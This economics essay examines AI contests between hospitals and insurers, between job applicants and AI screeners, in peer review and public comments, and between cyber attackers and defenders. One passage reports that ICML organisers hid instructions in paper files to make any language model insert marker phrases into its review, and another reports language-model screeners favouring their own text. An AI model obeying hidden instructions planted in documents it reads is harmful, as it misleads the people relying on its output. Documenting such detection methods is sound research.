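Hospitals were already coding stays as more severe before generative AI. The number of Medicare stays billed at the highest severity rose almost 20% between 2014 and 2019, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. The insurers' studies therefore need to show that AI sped up this trend.

It is hard to measure AI's effect on billing from claims, because they don't record whether software suggested a code. The association's analysts started with hospitals that had announced their use of AI. At one of them, a complexity rating rose 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. The analysts then found other hospitals nationwide with similar billing patterns. Counting those hospitals as evidence of AI's effect would be circular, because the analysts chose them for their rise in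 billing. Hospitals that buy coding software may also be the ones trying hardest to raise revenue in other ways, such as hiring consultants.

The University of California, San Francisco compared doctors who adopted AI scribes with doctors who didn't. Adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units, which measure the work that Medicare pays for. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, so about half of the extra billing came from additional visits and the rest from billing about 3% more per visit. Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups.

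It is unclear whether the extra codes are correct. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), an assessment by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, found few independent studies of accuracy and concluded that the effect on health spending is uncertain. Some AI scribes don't keep the recording, so nobody can check the note against what the patient said.

Accurate coding can also raise payments without any change in care. Suppose hospitals once recorded anaemia only in serious cases, and insurers set a higher price for patients with anaemia to match the cost of treating those cases. If software now records every mild case, each diagnosis may be right, but the hospital receives the serious-case price for a patient who needed a few iron tablets. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate but some don't influence the patient's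 care, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

### How insurers are responding

Some insurers now cut payments automatically. Since October 2025, Cigna has paid many level 4 and 5 visits one level lower unless the notes clearly support the higher level, according to HCC Buddy. The hospitals' association objects that insurers often make these cuts without reading the records, which forces doctors to appeal, and often reverse them on appeal. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after complaints, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict them.

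Across-the-board cuts also fall on doctors who never used AI, which is an example of the adoption trap. The Peterson Health Technology Institute points out that small, rural and independent providers are the least likely to have these tools, so they may lose income without having shared in the earlier gains.

The contest over prior authorisation is also escalating. Each round costs an insurer about $40–50 and the hospital or doctor $20–30. Participants in the Peterson workshop described "bot wars", in which automated systems on both sides increase the number of messages about each request. The institute has not yet found evidence that AI has lowered the average cost per claim after counting the price of the software.

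Mello and colleagues warn that tools for choosing which denials to appeal may learn from how each insurer has behaved. If an insurer rarely reverses its denials, the software will recommend against appealing them, which gives the insurer a reason to keep refusing. In the same brief, they doubt that human review is much protection, since a doctor who sees only an AI-written summary of the case may already be leaning towards its conclusion.

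### The federal rule on prior authorisation

A 2024 federal rule, CMS-0057-F, takes effect in stages. By 1 January 2027, the insurers it covers must offer a connection that lets a doctor's software check whether a treatment needs approval, submit the request and receive the answer. They must also decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the children's insurance programme and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but not most employers' plans. More than 50 insurers have promised that by 2027 they will answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests immediately.

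The rule should save money on requests that nobody disputes. Only 40% of prior authorisation transactions are fully automated, and many requests stall because of missing documents or mismatched names. But each insurer still decides what counts as medically necessary, because the rule standardises how the two sides exchange information. Four large insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedures between them, and all four require it for only 3% of these. When the two sides disagree about a request, a faster connection may only speed up the argument.

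### Who says they are gaining

Companies on both sides expect to save money. Roy and S K collected the companies' projections for Reuters in March 2026. The other figures below come from the studies already described.

| Who | Gain or loss | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth Group, insurer and owner of Optum | Nearly $1 billion saved in 2026 | The company |
| HCA Healthcare, hospital chain | About $400 million saved in 2026 | The company |
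| Humana, insurer | Over $100 million saved over a few years | The company |
| Doctors with AI scribes | About $3,044 a year each in extra revenue | UCSF |
| Hospitals with AI coding software | $5 of revenue for each $1 they pay | A vendor |
| Members of Blue Cross plans | Under $5 a year each lost, if premiums absorb the cost | Calculated from Niasse |

The rows can't be added together because they measure different things. If HCA needs fewer people to process bills, society saves their labour, but if a hospital collects more for the same treatment, the extra money comes from the insurer or its customers. UnitedHealth's projected saving is smaller than the nearly $1.5 billion it hopes to invest in AI in the same year, although some of that spending should bring returns later and much of it is for customer service.

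Vendors' claims are about four times UCSF's independent estimate of $3,044 a year per doctor. One scribe vendor advertises $13,000 a year in extra revenue per clinician, according to Wennberg and colleagues. The Peterson report gives $1,004 a month, or about $12,000 a year, for a hospital system that uses Suki's scribe. Vendors choose which customers to publicise, so UCSF's figure is the better guide. If a scribe cost $100 a month, a doctor gaining $3,044 a year would keep about 60% of it. At $250 a month, the vendor would get nearly all of it.

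The coding vendor's promise of $5 in extra revenue for every $1 spent implies that its fee is about a fifth of that revenue. Other firms charge a contingency fee, which is a share of what they win. Medicare pays private auditors a percentage of the improper payments they recover. In the audit programme's first national contracts, the fee was 9% to 12.5% on most claims, and auditors had to return it if the hospital won on appeal. In a trial that began in January 2026, Medicare also pays technology companies a share of the spending they prevent through AI-assisted prior authorisation.

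Similar fees are common in private insurance. R1 RCM, which runs hospitals' billing departments, had revenue of $2.25 billion in 2023, mostly from fees that depend on how much its customers collect. MultiPlan, which helps insurers pay less for care outside their networks, took in $961 million that year, mostly as a percentage of the savings. These figures include work done by staff and older software, so they don't measure AI revenue. But they suggest that vendors in this market take perhaps a tenth to a fifth of what they win for a customer, well below what a single supplier could take in the arms-dealer model.

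How much each side spends on AI is less clear. Menlo Ventures, an investor in healthcare AI, estimated that hospitals and health systems spent about $1 billion on AI in 2025 and insurers only about $50 million, as Roy and S K report. The insurers' figure probably leaves out software they build themselves, since UnitedHealth alone plans to spend 30 times as much in 2026. The best estimate of the fight's total cost predates most of these tools. Providers spent $25.7 billion to get claims settled in 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025).

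### Firms that work for both sides

UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, one of the country's largest insurers, and Optum, which sells billing services to hospitals and claims-review software to insurers. The group can therefore pay bills that were prepared with its own software. Optum also employs or contracts with around 90,000 doctors.

Optum's incentive to hold back depends on how much of a hospital's income comes from UnitedHealthcare, which has the same parent company. Suppose Optum's software raises a hospital's income by $100 and Optum charges $20. If UnitedHealthcare pays 15% of the hospital's bills, the parent company pays $15 of the increase, earns $20 and comes out $5 ahead before the cost of running the software. Rival insurers and other payers bear the other $85. If UnitedHealthcare pays 40% of the bills, the parent company loses $20 and would do better to sell a weaker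 tool or none. Many large employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire UnitedHealthcare only to administer the plan, which reduces the parent company's loss.

The US Department of Justice raised a related worry in 2022, when it sued to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare, a company that carries claims between hospitals and insurers. The department argued that UnitedHealth could use the data to learn about rival insurers. The judge allowed the purchase, reasoning in part that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum would lose its outside customers if it misused their data. That reasoning holds only if customers can detect misuse and can switch to another company.

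A firm trusted by both sides could also end some of the disputes. Optum and the Cleveland Clinic piloted a system that checks a prescription against the insurer's rules before the doctor submits it. Optum reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own figures, but it makes sense that doctors who know the rules in advance will submit fewer requests that get denied.

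Abridge, which sells AI scribes to hospitals, is working with Highmark Health on a similar system for approving treatment during the visit. Highmark owns both hospitals and a Blue Cross insurer, so it both bills for care and pays for it. Wennberg and colleagues also list Abridge as an example of the technology that spread while coding intensity rose. The same product can therefore raise or lower an insurer's costs, depending on who decides how it is used.

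Most vendors still sell to only one side, according to Mello and colleagues, and the other side's use of AI helps them sell. For example, Cotiviti, which reviews claims for insurers, tells its customers in a blog post (*The impact of AI-driven provider billing on health plans*) that doctors' faster and more sophisticated tools create new challenges for insurers.

### How well does the contest model fit?

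Both sides behave much as the model predicts. HCA's chief financial officer described the company's AI as a response to growing denials and underpayments by insurers, and insurers describe their new tools as a response to aggressive coding. The lack of any measured system-wide saving also fits the earlier result that cheaper effort need not reduce total spending, but nobody has yet compared the two sides' combined costs before and after AI.

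The model's assumption that insurers lose whatever hospitals win fits less well. Insurers can raise the next year's premiums, so employers and patients eventually pay much of the bill. Federal law also requires insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, leaving at most 20% or 15% for administration and profit. When higher medical costs push up premiums, that share is worth more dollars. An insurer therefore has more reason to fight a rise in coding during the current year, when its premiums are fixed, than afterwards.

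Payers can also lower their rates when hospitals in general code more thoroughly. When Medicare introduced more detailed diagnosis groups in 2007, officials expected hospitals to code more thoroughly. Congress later ordered Medicare to recover $11 billion of the resulting extra payments through lower rates, which applied to every hospital, including any that had not improved its coding. If private insurers respond to AI in the same way, hospitals as a group will lose most of what they have gained, but each will still need AI coding software to avoid falling behind the others.

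Hughes (2026) reported in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* that Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term and save money later. Nearly 70% of actuaries in a survey by the accounting firm PwC put AI documentation and coding among their top three cost drivers, according to Digital Health Insights, but labour and supplies still account for more of the rise in healthcare costs (Fortune, 2026).

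For patients, AI may matter most in disputes that nobody used to pursue. Patients and doctors appeal only about 12% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage plans deny, yet 82% of those appeals succeed. For every 1,000 denials, that is about 120 appeals and 98 reversals, leaving 880 unchallenged. If AI made appealing so easy that those 880 were appealed too, and they succeeded half as often, about 360 more patients would get the treatment their doctor ordered.

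The news service Stateline has reported on patients who use AI to fight their insurers. Claimable charges about $40 to prepare an appeal, and Counterforce Health offers its tool to patients free. Each extra appeal adds to the administrative cost, which is treated as waste in the model. But a successful appeal of a wrongful denial gets the patient treatment they were entitled to, which can be worth far more than the paperwork costs.

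## What happens when applicants and reviewers both use AI?

An insurer can check an appeal against the patient's record, but an employer reading a cover letter often can't check much, so it treats good writing as evidence of a good applicant. Economists call such evidence a signal, and Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973 with education as his main example. A signal is informative only if weaker applicants find it harder to produce, and AI makes writing easier for everybody.

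### A signal in numbers

Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak. A strong worker is worth 100 to an employer and a weak one 60, and employers pay people what they seem to be worth. If employers can't tell the two groups apart, they pay everyone the average, 80.

Before AI, each unit of quality in a cover letter takes a strong applicant time and effort worth 1, and a weak applicant time and effort worth 4. Employers pay 100 to anyone whose letter has a quality of at least 10. A weak applicant would have to put in effort worth 40 to gain 40 in pay, so the letter isn't worth writing. A strong applicant puts in effort worth only 10. The letter therefore separates the two groups, even though writing it makes nobody better at the job.

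The letter has to be good enough that a weak applicant would have to spend the whole pay gap of 40 to write it. The strong applicant therefore spends 40 × (strong applicant's cost ÷ weak applicant's cost), so only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost per unit of quality (strong, weak) | Quality needed | Strong applicant spends | Strong nets | Weak nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (1, 4) | 10 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
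| AI helps both equally (0.1, 0.4) | 100 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| AI helps the weak more (0.1, 0.2) | 200 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| AI helps the strong more (0.1, 1) | 40 | 4 | 96 | 60 |
| AI writes every letter at no cost | No letter is enough | 0 | 80 | 80 |

In the third row, writing costs the strong applicant a tenth of what it did, but she spends twice as much on it because weak applicants can now imitate her more easily. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) gets the same result in a fuller model, where the extra signalling can cost more than AI saves. In the last row, the letter carries no information. Weak applicants gain 20 and strong ones lose 10, and together they are better off because nobody spends anything on letters. But the example leaves out the harm from hiring the wrong person.

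Which row applies depends on who gains more from AI. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode, the economist Bo Cowgill explains that AI can reduce the differences between people or make skill easier to see. In his experiment with job applications and start-up pitches, AI made employers and investors less accurate at screening.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence from actual hiring comes from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so they need a quick way to sort them.

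In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the site's coding jobs. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job description, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before AI writing tools were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. Once AI tools spread, employers paid much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better tailored ones had taken less effort.

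Galdin and Silbert then fitted a version of Spence's model to the earlier data and simulated the same market with no written signal. Without it, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% and workers' surplus by 4%. Employers' surplus rose by less than 1%, because lower pay made up for weaker hires. Total surplus fell by only 1%. The simulation shows an extreme case, since the real letters still carried some information.

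Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what happened when the site launched its writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch, using about 5 million cover letters from an eight-month period.

Using the tool raised the overlap between a letter and the job description by 1.36 standard deviations, and the weakest writers improved most. It also raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%. This estimate is only weakly significant, and the effect faded after two months, perhaps because employers learned to recognise the letters. Across the market, the link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 51%, and the link between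 tailoring and a job offer by 79%. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not be the only cause of these declines.

Employers relied a little more on workers' past reviews, which became 5% better at predicting who would be contacted. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is right, work histories are a poor replacement for cover letters.

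The cheapest plan with the tool cost $8.95 a month and allowed 100 applications. At first, a worker who used the tool for all 100 could expect about 3.6 extra contacts, at roughly $2.50 each. Two months later the advantage had mostly gone, but the plan still cost $8.95. Part of that fee paid for the extra applications, so it's unclear how much of it was for the tool.

*Labor market signals* (2026, *Journal of Labor Economics*) also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most. The better letters did not win them more interviews, because the improvement was in standardised passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that applicants had written themselves.

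### When the screening model prefers its own writing

When applications take less effort to write, employers have more of them to read. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that applications had risen 45% in a year, and many employers now use language models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether these models favour text they wrote themselves (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025). They took 2,245 résumés written before generative AI was common and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, without being told which was which, and picked the stronger.

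The larger models favoured their own versions by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjusting for features of the writing such as length and tone. At 82 points, a model would choose its own text about 91 times in 100. They did this even when human judges thought the original was better.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four out of ten résumés, five of which had summaries the same model had written. Those five were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones. At 60%, an applicant using the employer's model would have a 49% chance of an interview, compared with 31% for one writing unaided. If an interview were worth $500 to an applicant, switching to the employer's model would be worth about $90. But if all ten switched, each would have a 40% chance, the same as if none had.

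When an employer buys a model for screening, applicants become willing to pay more for the same model. The vendor earns money from both sides without having to make applicants' letters any more useful to the employer.

Applicants have less incentive to buy the model an employer uses when other applicants also use AI. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of rival models by 12 to 16 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. Applicants also rarely know which model an employer uses.

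Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models on a larger scale. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the results from 1 to 10. The scoring models largely agreed on which writers were best. The most favoured writer's advantage over the average was 0.45 points when they saw only the letter, but 0.12 when they also saw the CV, as an employer normally would. With the CV included, the largest bonus that any model gave its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself none.

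In the worst case, every strong candidate used the least favoured AI writer and every weaker candidate used a top one. The choice of writer then pushed about 2 of the 25 strong candidates off the shortlist. Random variation in the scores pushed off about 2 more, as it did even when everyone used the same writer. The two least favoured writers were small models that run free on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues see this as a penalty for people who can't pay, but that probably overstates the problem, since the big companies also offer free versions of their chatbots.

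The preference mostly came from ordinary features of the text, especially how closely the letter matched the job advertisement. An applicant therefore has more reason to buy a good model than to find out which one the employer uses. Employers can also reduce the bias with simple changes. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who had written a résumé, GPT-4o's preference for itself fell from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA's from 79 to 30. Having two small models vote alongside the main one reduced GPT-4o's preference to 30 and LLaMA's to 23.

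### AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

In academic publishing, the people who write papers also review one another's, usually without pay. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Another leading AI conference, ICLR, received 19,525 papers for 2026 and 76,139 reviews. If each review took three hours, reviewers spent about 228,000 hours, or more than 110 years of full-time work.

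AI's share of the writing in conference submissions has risen quickly. In 2026 the conference NeurIPS required authors in its track for opinion papers to do most of the writing themselves. NeurIPS (2026) reported that software meant to recognise AI text flagged every passage in 28% of the submissions, up from 8% in 2025. In its track for datasets, the share rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. The organisers rejected 178 opinion papers, 18% of the total, and asked for proof that 123 more complied with the rule. They argued that an author who submits AI-written text leaves the work of checking it to the reviewers. At ICLR, for example, many papers cited publications that didn't exist, and at least three people had to check each paper that the conference's software flagged.

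Reviewers use AI too. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) based its estimate on about 70,000 reviews for the 2026 conference. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), more than half of the reviews showed some sign of AI use, while only 9% of the papers were more than half AI-written. The 21% estimate is uncertain. On a sample of about 600 papers from the same conference, *Sem-Detect* (2026) classed only 5% of reviews as fully AI-written and 61% as human reviews that AI had polished, while a detector from Emi's company, Pangram, classed 24% as fully AI-written. Such estimates depend heavily on how to count a review that a person drafted and a model reworded.

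ICML 2026 tried to catch reviewers who broke a promise not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted. This method caught only reviewers who gave the file to a model and pasted in the answer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

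ICML also ran an experiment, randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to the ban or to a rule that allowed limited AI help. Which rule applied made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer. Because many people broke the ban, the experiment is a better test of the policy's effect than of the effect of AI use. But *MELD* (2026) also found that reviews at ICLR 2025 that looked AI-written gave papers nearly the same ratings as other reviews did.

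AI may even review better than people do. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and the AI reviews did better on every measure they could devise. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were which, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

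Readers can gain when authors use AI to check their papers before submitting them. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now do this and sometimes find serious mistakes. He compared 656 mathematics papers posted online before August 2026 with 137 posted in August and September. The share with a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, fell from 6% to 1.5%. The 1.5% is only two papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But the share in which he found no errors rose from 36% to 61%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Readers of cover letters don't gain in this way, because a better letter doesn't make the applicant better.

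### Public comments written and read by AI

Government agencies ask the public to comment on proposed rules. A comment can contain a useful argument, and it can also signal that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing it. Software had weakened that signal before generative AI. Schneier and Sanders recount that when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against it, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour.

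Agencies could dismiss those comments because so many were generic, but AI can make every comment different and specific. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 estimate that people had used AI for a fifth of the submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congressional staff already use AI to handle letters from the public.

A good argument in an AI-written comment is as useful to an agency as the same argument from a person. But the agency loses a way to tell how many people care, because ten thousand distinct, well-informed comments might now come from ten thousand citizens or from one lobbying firm. The agency would keep most of the useful information if it used AI to pull out and group the arguments, but it would lose the arguments too if it used AI to write polite replies instead.

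### Who gains from help with writing?

Help with writing can also remove a barrier unrelated to the job. Before generative AI was common, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave some jobseekers on an online hiring platform software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in their résumés. Those jobseekers were 8% more likely to be hired, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. If good writing had been a signal of ability, those employers would probably have been disappointed. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers see ability that is already there.

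The experiment gave the software to some jobseekers and not others, so part of the 8% gain probably came at the expense of people without it. The gain might be much smaller if everyone had the software. The lack of complaints from employers is better evidence that the help did no harm.

This result and Galdin and Silbert's can both be right, because the two studies measure different things. Correcting the spelling in a résumé makes it easier to read. Tailoring a proposal used to show that a worker had read the job description and wanted the job, and a generated proposal doesn't show that. Cui and colleagues found that people who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get an offer, so some of that information remains, but most workers sent the draft with little or no change.

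People who are good at the job but not at writing in the employer's language have the most to gain. In the example above, a strong applicant who writes slowly in English might find letters as hard to write as a weak applicant does. Employers would take her for weak and pay her 60. If AI made letters useless, she would get 80, while a fluent strong applicant would fall from 90 to 80. Galdin and Silbert's simulation may miss gains like hers because it infers ability partly from the effort people put into their proposals, so it may rate a good programmer with poor English as less able. The conference rules make some allowance for such people, as NeurIPS permits copy-editing by AI and treats translation as a borderline case.

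Newcomers may lose out. When employers rely on work histories instead of cover letters, a freelancer without reviews can't benefit. In 2027, ICLR will allow researchers who have never published at a major conference in the field to submit only one paper, while others may submit up to 20.

Employers can also add to the volume. In another experiment on an online hiring platform, Wiles and Horton gave employers AI help with writing job advertisements. Employers posted more advertisements but did not hire more people, so applicants had more to read and answer for the same number of hires.

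## Does shared AI favour attackers and fraudsters, or those who stop them?

A lender who judges a payslip by its looks has much the same problem as an employer who judges a cover letter by its polish, except that the payslip may be forged. Equal access to AI probably helps the forger, but it may help the defender when both sides are searching the same program for flaws. Which side benefits therefore depends on what each is trying to do with AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) casts doubt on the usefulness of a single verdict, because people mean different things by the balance between attack and defence, such as how often attacks happen or how much damage they do.

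### Holes, goods and forgeries

Suppose a program has ten flaws that would let an attacker in, and fixing a flaw makes it useless to the attacker. If AI lets both sides find all ten, the defender can fix them all. Better searching on both sides eventually helps the defender, because there is a limited number of flaws to find.

Defenders can't fix some weak points and can only watch them. Suppose a warehouse has ten places where a thief could climb in, and enough guards for five. A thief who picks a place at random finds it unguarded half the time. If AI reveals 100 such places to both sides, the warehouse can still guard only five, so the thief finds an unguarded one 95% of the time. Equal access to AI favours the thief here, unless AI also lets the warehouse watch many more places, for example by monitoring cameras.

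Better tests favour buyers who can test the quality of goods directly. A dishonest gold dealer who owns the same testing machine learns only that his metal will fail the test.

A payslip is genuine only if an employer really paid that salary, so a lender who looks only at the page is judging by appearance. If the lender's software accepts one forgery in 100, a forger who can't use that software has to send about 100 forgeries to get one accepted, and the lender will probably notice. A forger with the same software can make 100 drafts privately and send only the one that passes. As the software gets better at describing what a genuine payslip looks like, forgers can use it to make better forgeries.

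### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens to software flaws as attackers and defenders both put in more effort. They count the flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed. If the two sides search independently, this is:

attacker's finds × share of all flaws that the defender missed

For a program with 100 flaws, equal effort on both sides gives:

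| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If AI makes both sides ten times better at finding flaws, who benefits depends on where they start. If each side goes from finding 5 flaws to finding 50, the number known only to the attacker rises from about 5 to 25. If each goes from 10 to 100, that number falls from 9 to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a ground invasion, where an attacker can concentrate on gaps in a thin defensive line until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front.

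Their simple formula assumes that two searchers don't tend to find the same flaws. If they do, the defender gains, because its fixes remove more of the flaws the attacker would have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might produce more overlap than human searchers do. This suggests that a shared vendor could help defenders. If both sides used the same model and found the same 50 flaws, the attacker would have none that the defender had missed, instead of 25.

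The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If companies use AI to write much more software, they may add flaws as fast as they find them. Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat everyone who wants a flaw fixed as a single defender, but in practice each company has to install the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points to organisations that are slow to invest in security, and these may never reach the favourable end of the table.

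### Attackers who wear down the defence

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, neither side does anything to make the other's tools worse. Real attackers do, by studying a company's defences and looking for ways around them. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this to a Tullock contest. The chance of a breach is:

q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side has AI, and h is how much AI multiplies the attacker's strength. For the defender, d is the investment in AI, δ is how well each unit of that investment works, and s is how many useful warning signs the defender can process. The attacker's spending on AI raises h and lowers δ, so it both strengthens the attack and weakens the defence.

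Suppose q₀ is 20%, the attacker's AI doubles its strength, and the defender's AI is worth 3 (the value of δds) until the attacker wears it down. These numbers are invented:

| Who has AI | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% |
| Attacker only | 33% |
| Defender only | 6% |
| Both, defence keeps its full strength | 11% |
| Both, defence loses half its strength | 17% |
| Both, defence loses four-fifths of its strength | 24% |

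When both sides have AI, the defender is better off than before unless the attacker can wear down most of the defence. The model doesn't determine which of the last three rows is realistic, because that depends on how quickly real defences lose their value.

In this model, a defender's spending on AI can provoke the attacker to spend more. If the defender has no AI, the attacker has nothing to undermine. The more AI the defender buys, the more the attacker gains from undermining it. Eventually the defence becomes so strong that the attacker cuts back, which resembles the discouragement effect in ordinary contests. The earlier rise in the attacker's spending is the opposite of that effect.

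Bono compares how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach with how much one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. The defender has the advantage when the ratio of the first to the second is below 1. The ratio rises as the defender invests, because the attacker has more to undermine.

Most companies have many places to defend, such as email, cloud accounts and staff laptops. If a security team has a fixed amount of attention and divides it equally, ten places get a tenth each. But a strange login to a cloud account may help the team recognise a suspicious email, so warning signs in one place can help protect another. Bono calls this signal cross-correlation. (His signals are traces of an attack, unlike the costly evidence of quality that a job applicant sends.) If the ratio for a single place starts at 0.5, the formula gives:

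| Places to defend | No sharing of warnings | 10% sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

With full sharing, each place again benefits from all the team's attention, so the ratio no longer depends on the number of places. Even 10% sharing removes most of the damage for a company with 100 places to defend.

Bono writes that sharing completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more places to attack. That is true of the ratio, but not of the chance that an attacker gets in somewhere. If each place has an independent 1% chance of a breach, ten places have about a 10% chance of at least one breach and 100 places have about a 63% chance. Sharing also can't stop the initial break-in when attackers reach a company through one of its suppliers, as Bono acknowledges, though it may help the company notice what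 the attackers do next.

### What Bono proves and what he argues

The result about sharing is a theorem, but it covers only a single defender that links warnings from its own identical systems. Bono also proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides spend money on AI, under some conditions on how fast the attacker's returns diminish and the defence wears down. If there is only one equilibrium of any kind, spending settles there from any starting point. Another theorem, that linking warnings can push attackers from elaborate attacks to simpler ones, is weaker than it sounds because it assumes most of its conclusion, namely that elaborate attacks are profitable without linking and unprofitable with enough of it.

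Bono argues that companies overinvest in private defence, because an attacker who finds one company well protected moves on to another. The protected company gains, but society does not, because the crime has only moved. He also argues that companies underinvest in pooling their warnings, because a company that contributes helps everybody and receives only a small part of the benefit. These are economic arguments, and Bono says he has not derived either result from a model with several defenders.

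Car theft provides some evidence for the general logic. In 1998 Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it discourages them from stealing any car. They estimated that owners who bought Lojack received less than a tenth of its total benefit, and few people bought it. A visible steering-wheel lock is closer to private defence, since it may just send the thief to another car.

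The overinvestment claim is harder to reconcile with what British officials see. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Both could be true if banks spend too much on outdoing one another while hospitals and councils spend too little. A weakly defended company can also endanger its customers and suppliers, and Bono's argument about diverting attackers to other targets leaves out this reason for underinvestment.

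Bono works in Microsoft's Security division and, according to his staff profile, Microsoft's *James Bono*, also studies demand and the market for security products. His paper concludes that large platforms that combine many customers' warnings may be especially important, and Microsoft sells such a platform. Readers can check the algebra, but this commercial interest is a reason for caution about the part he argues without proof.

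### Attacks and patches in 2026

Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates. In early November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws. This is what we would expect if defenders were reducing the number of flaws left to exploit.

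On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI agents with software built by security teams to test their own defences. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and it cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses it exploited were new. The agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

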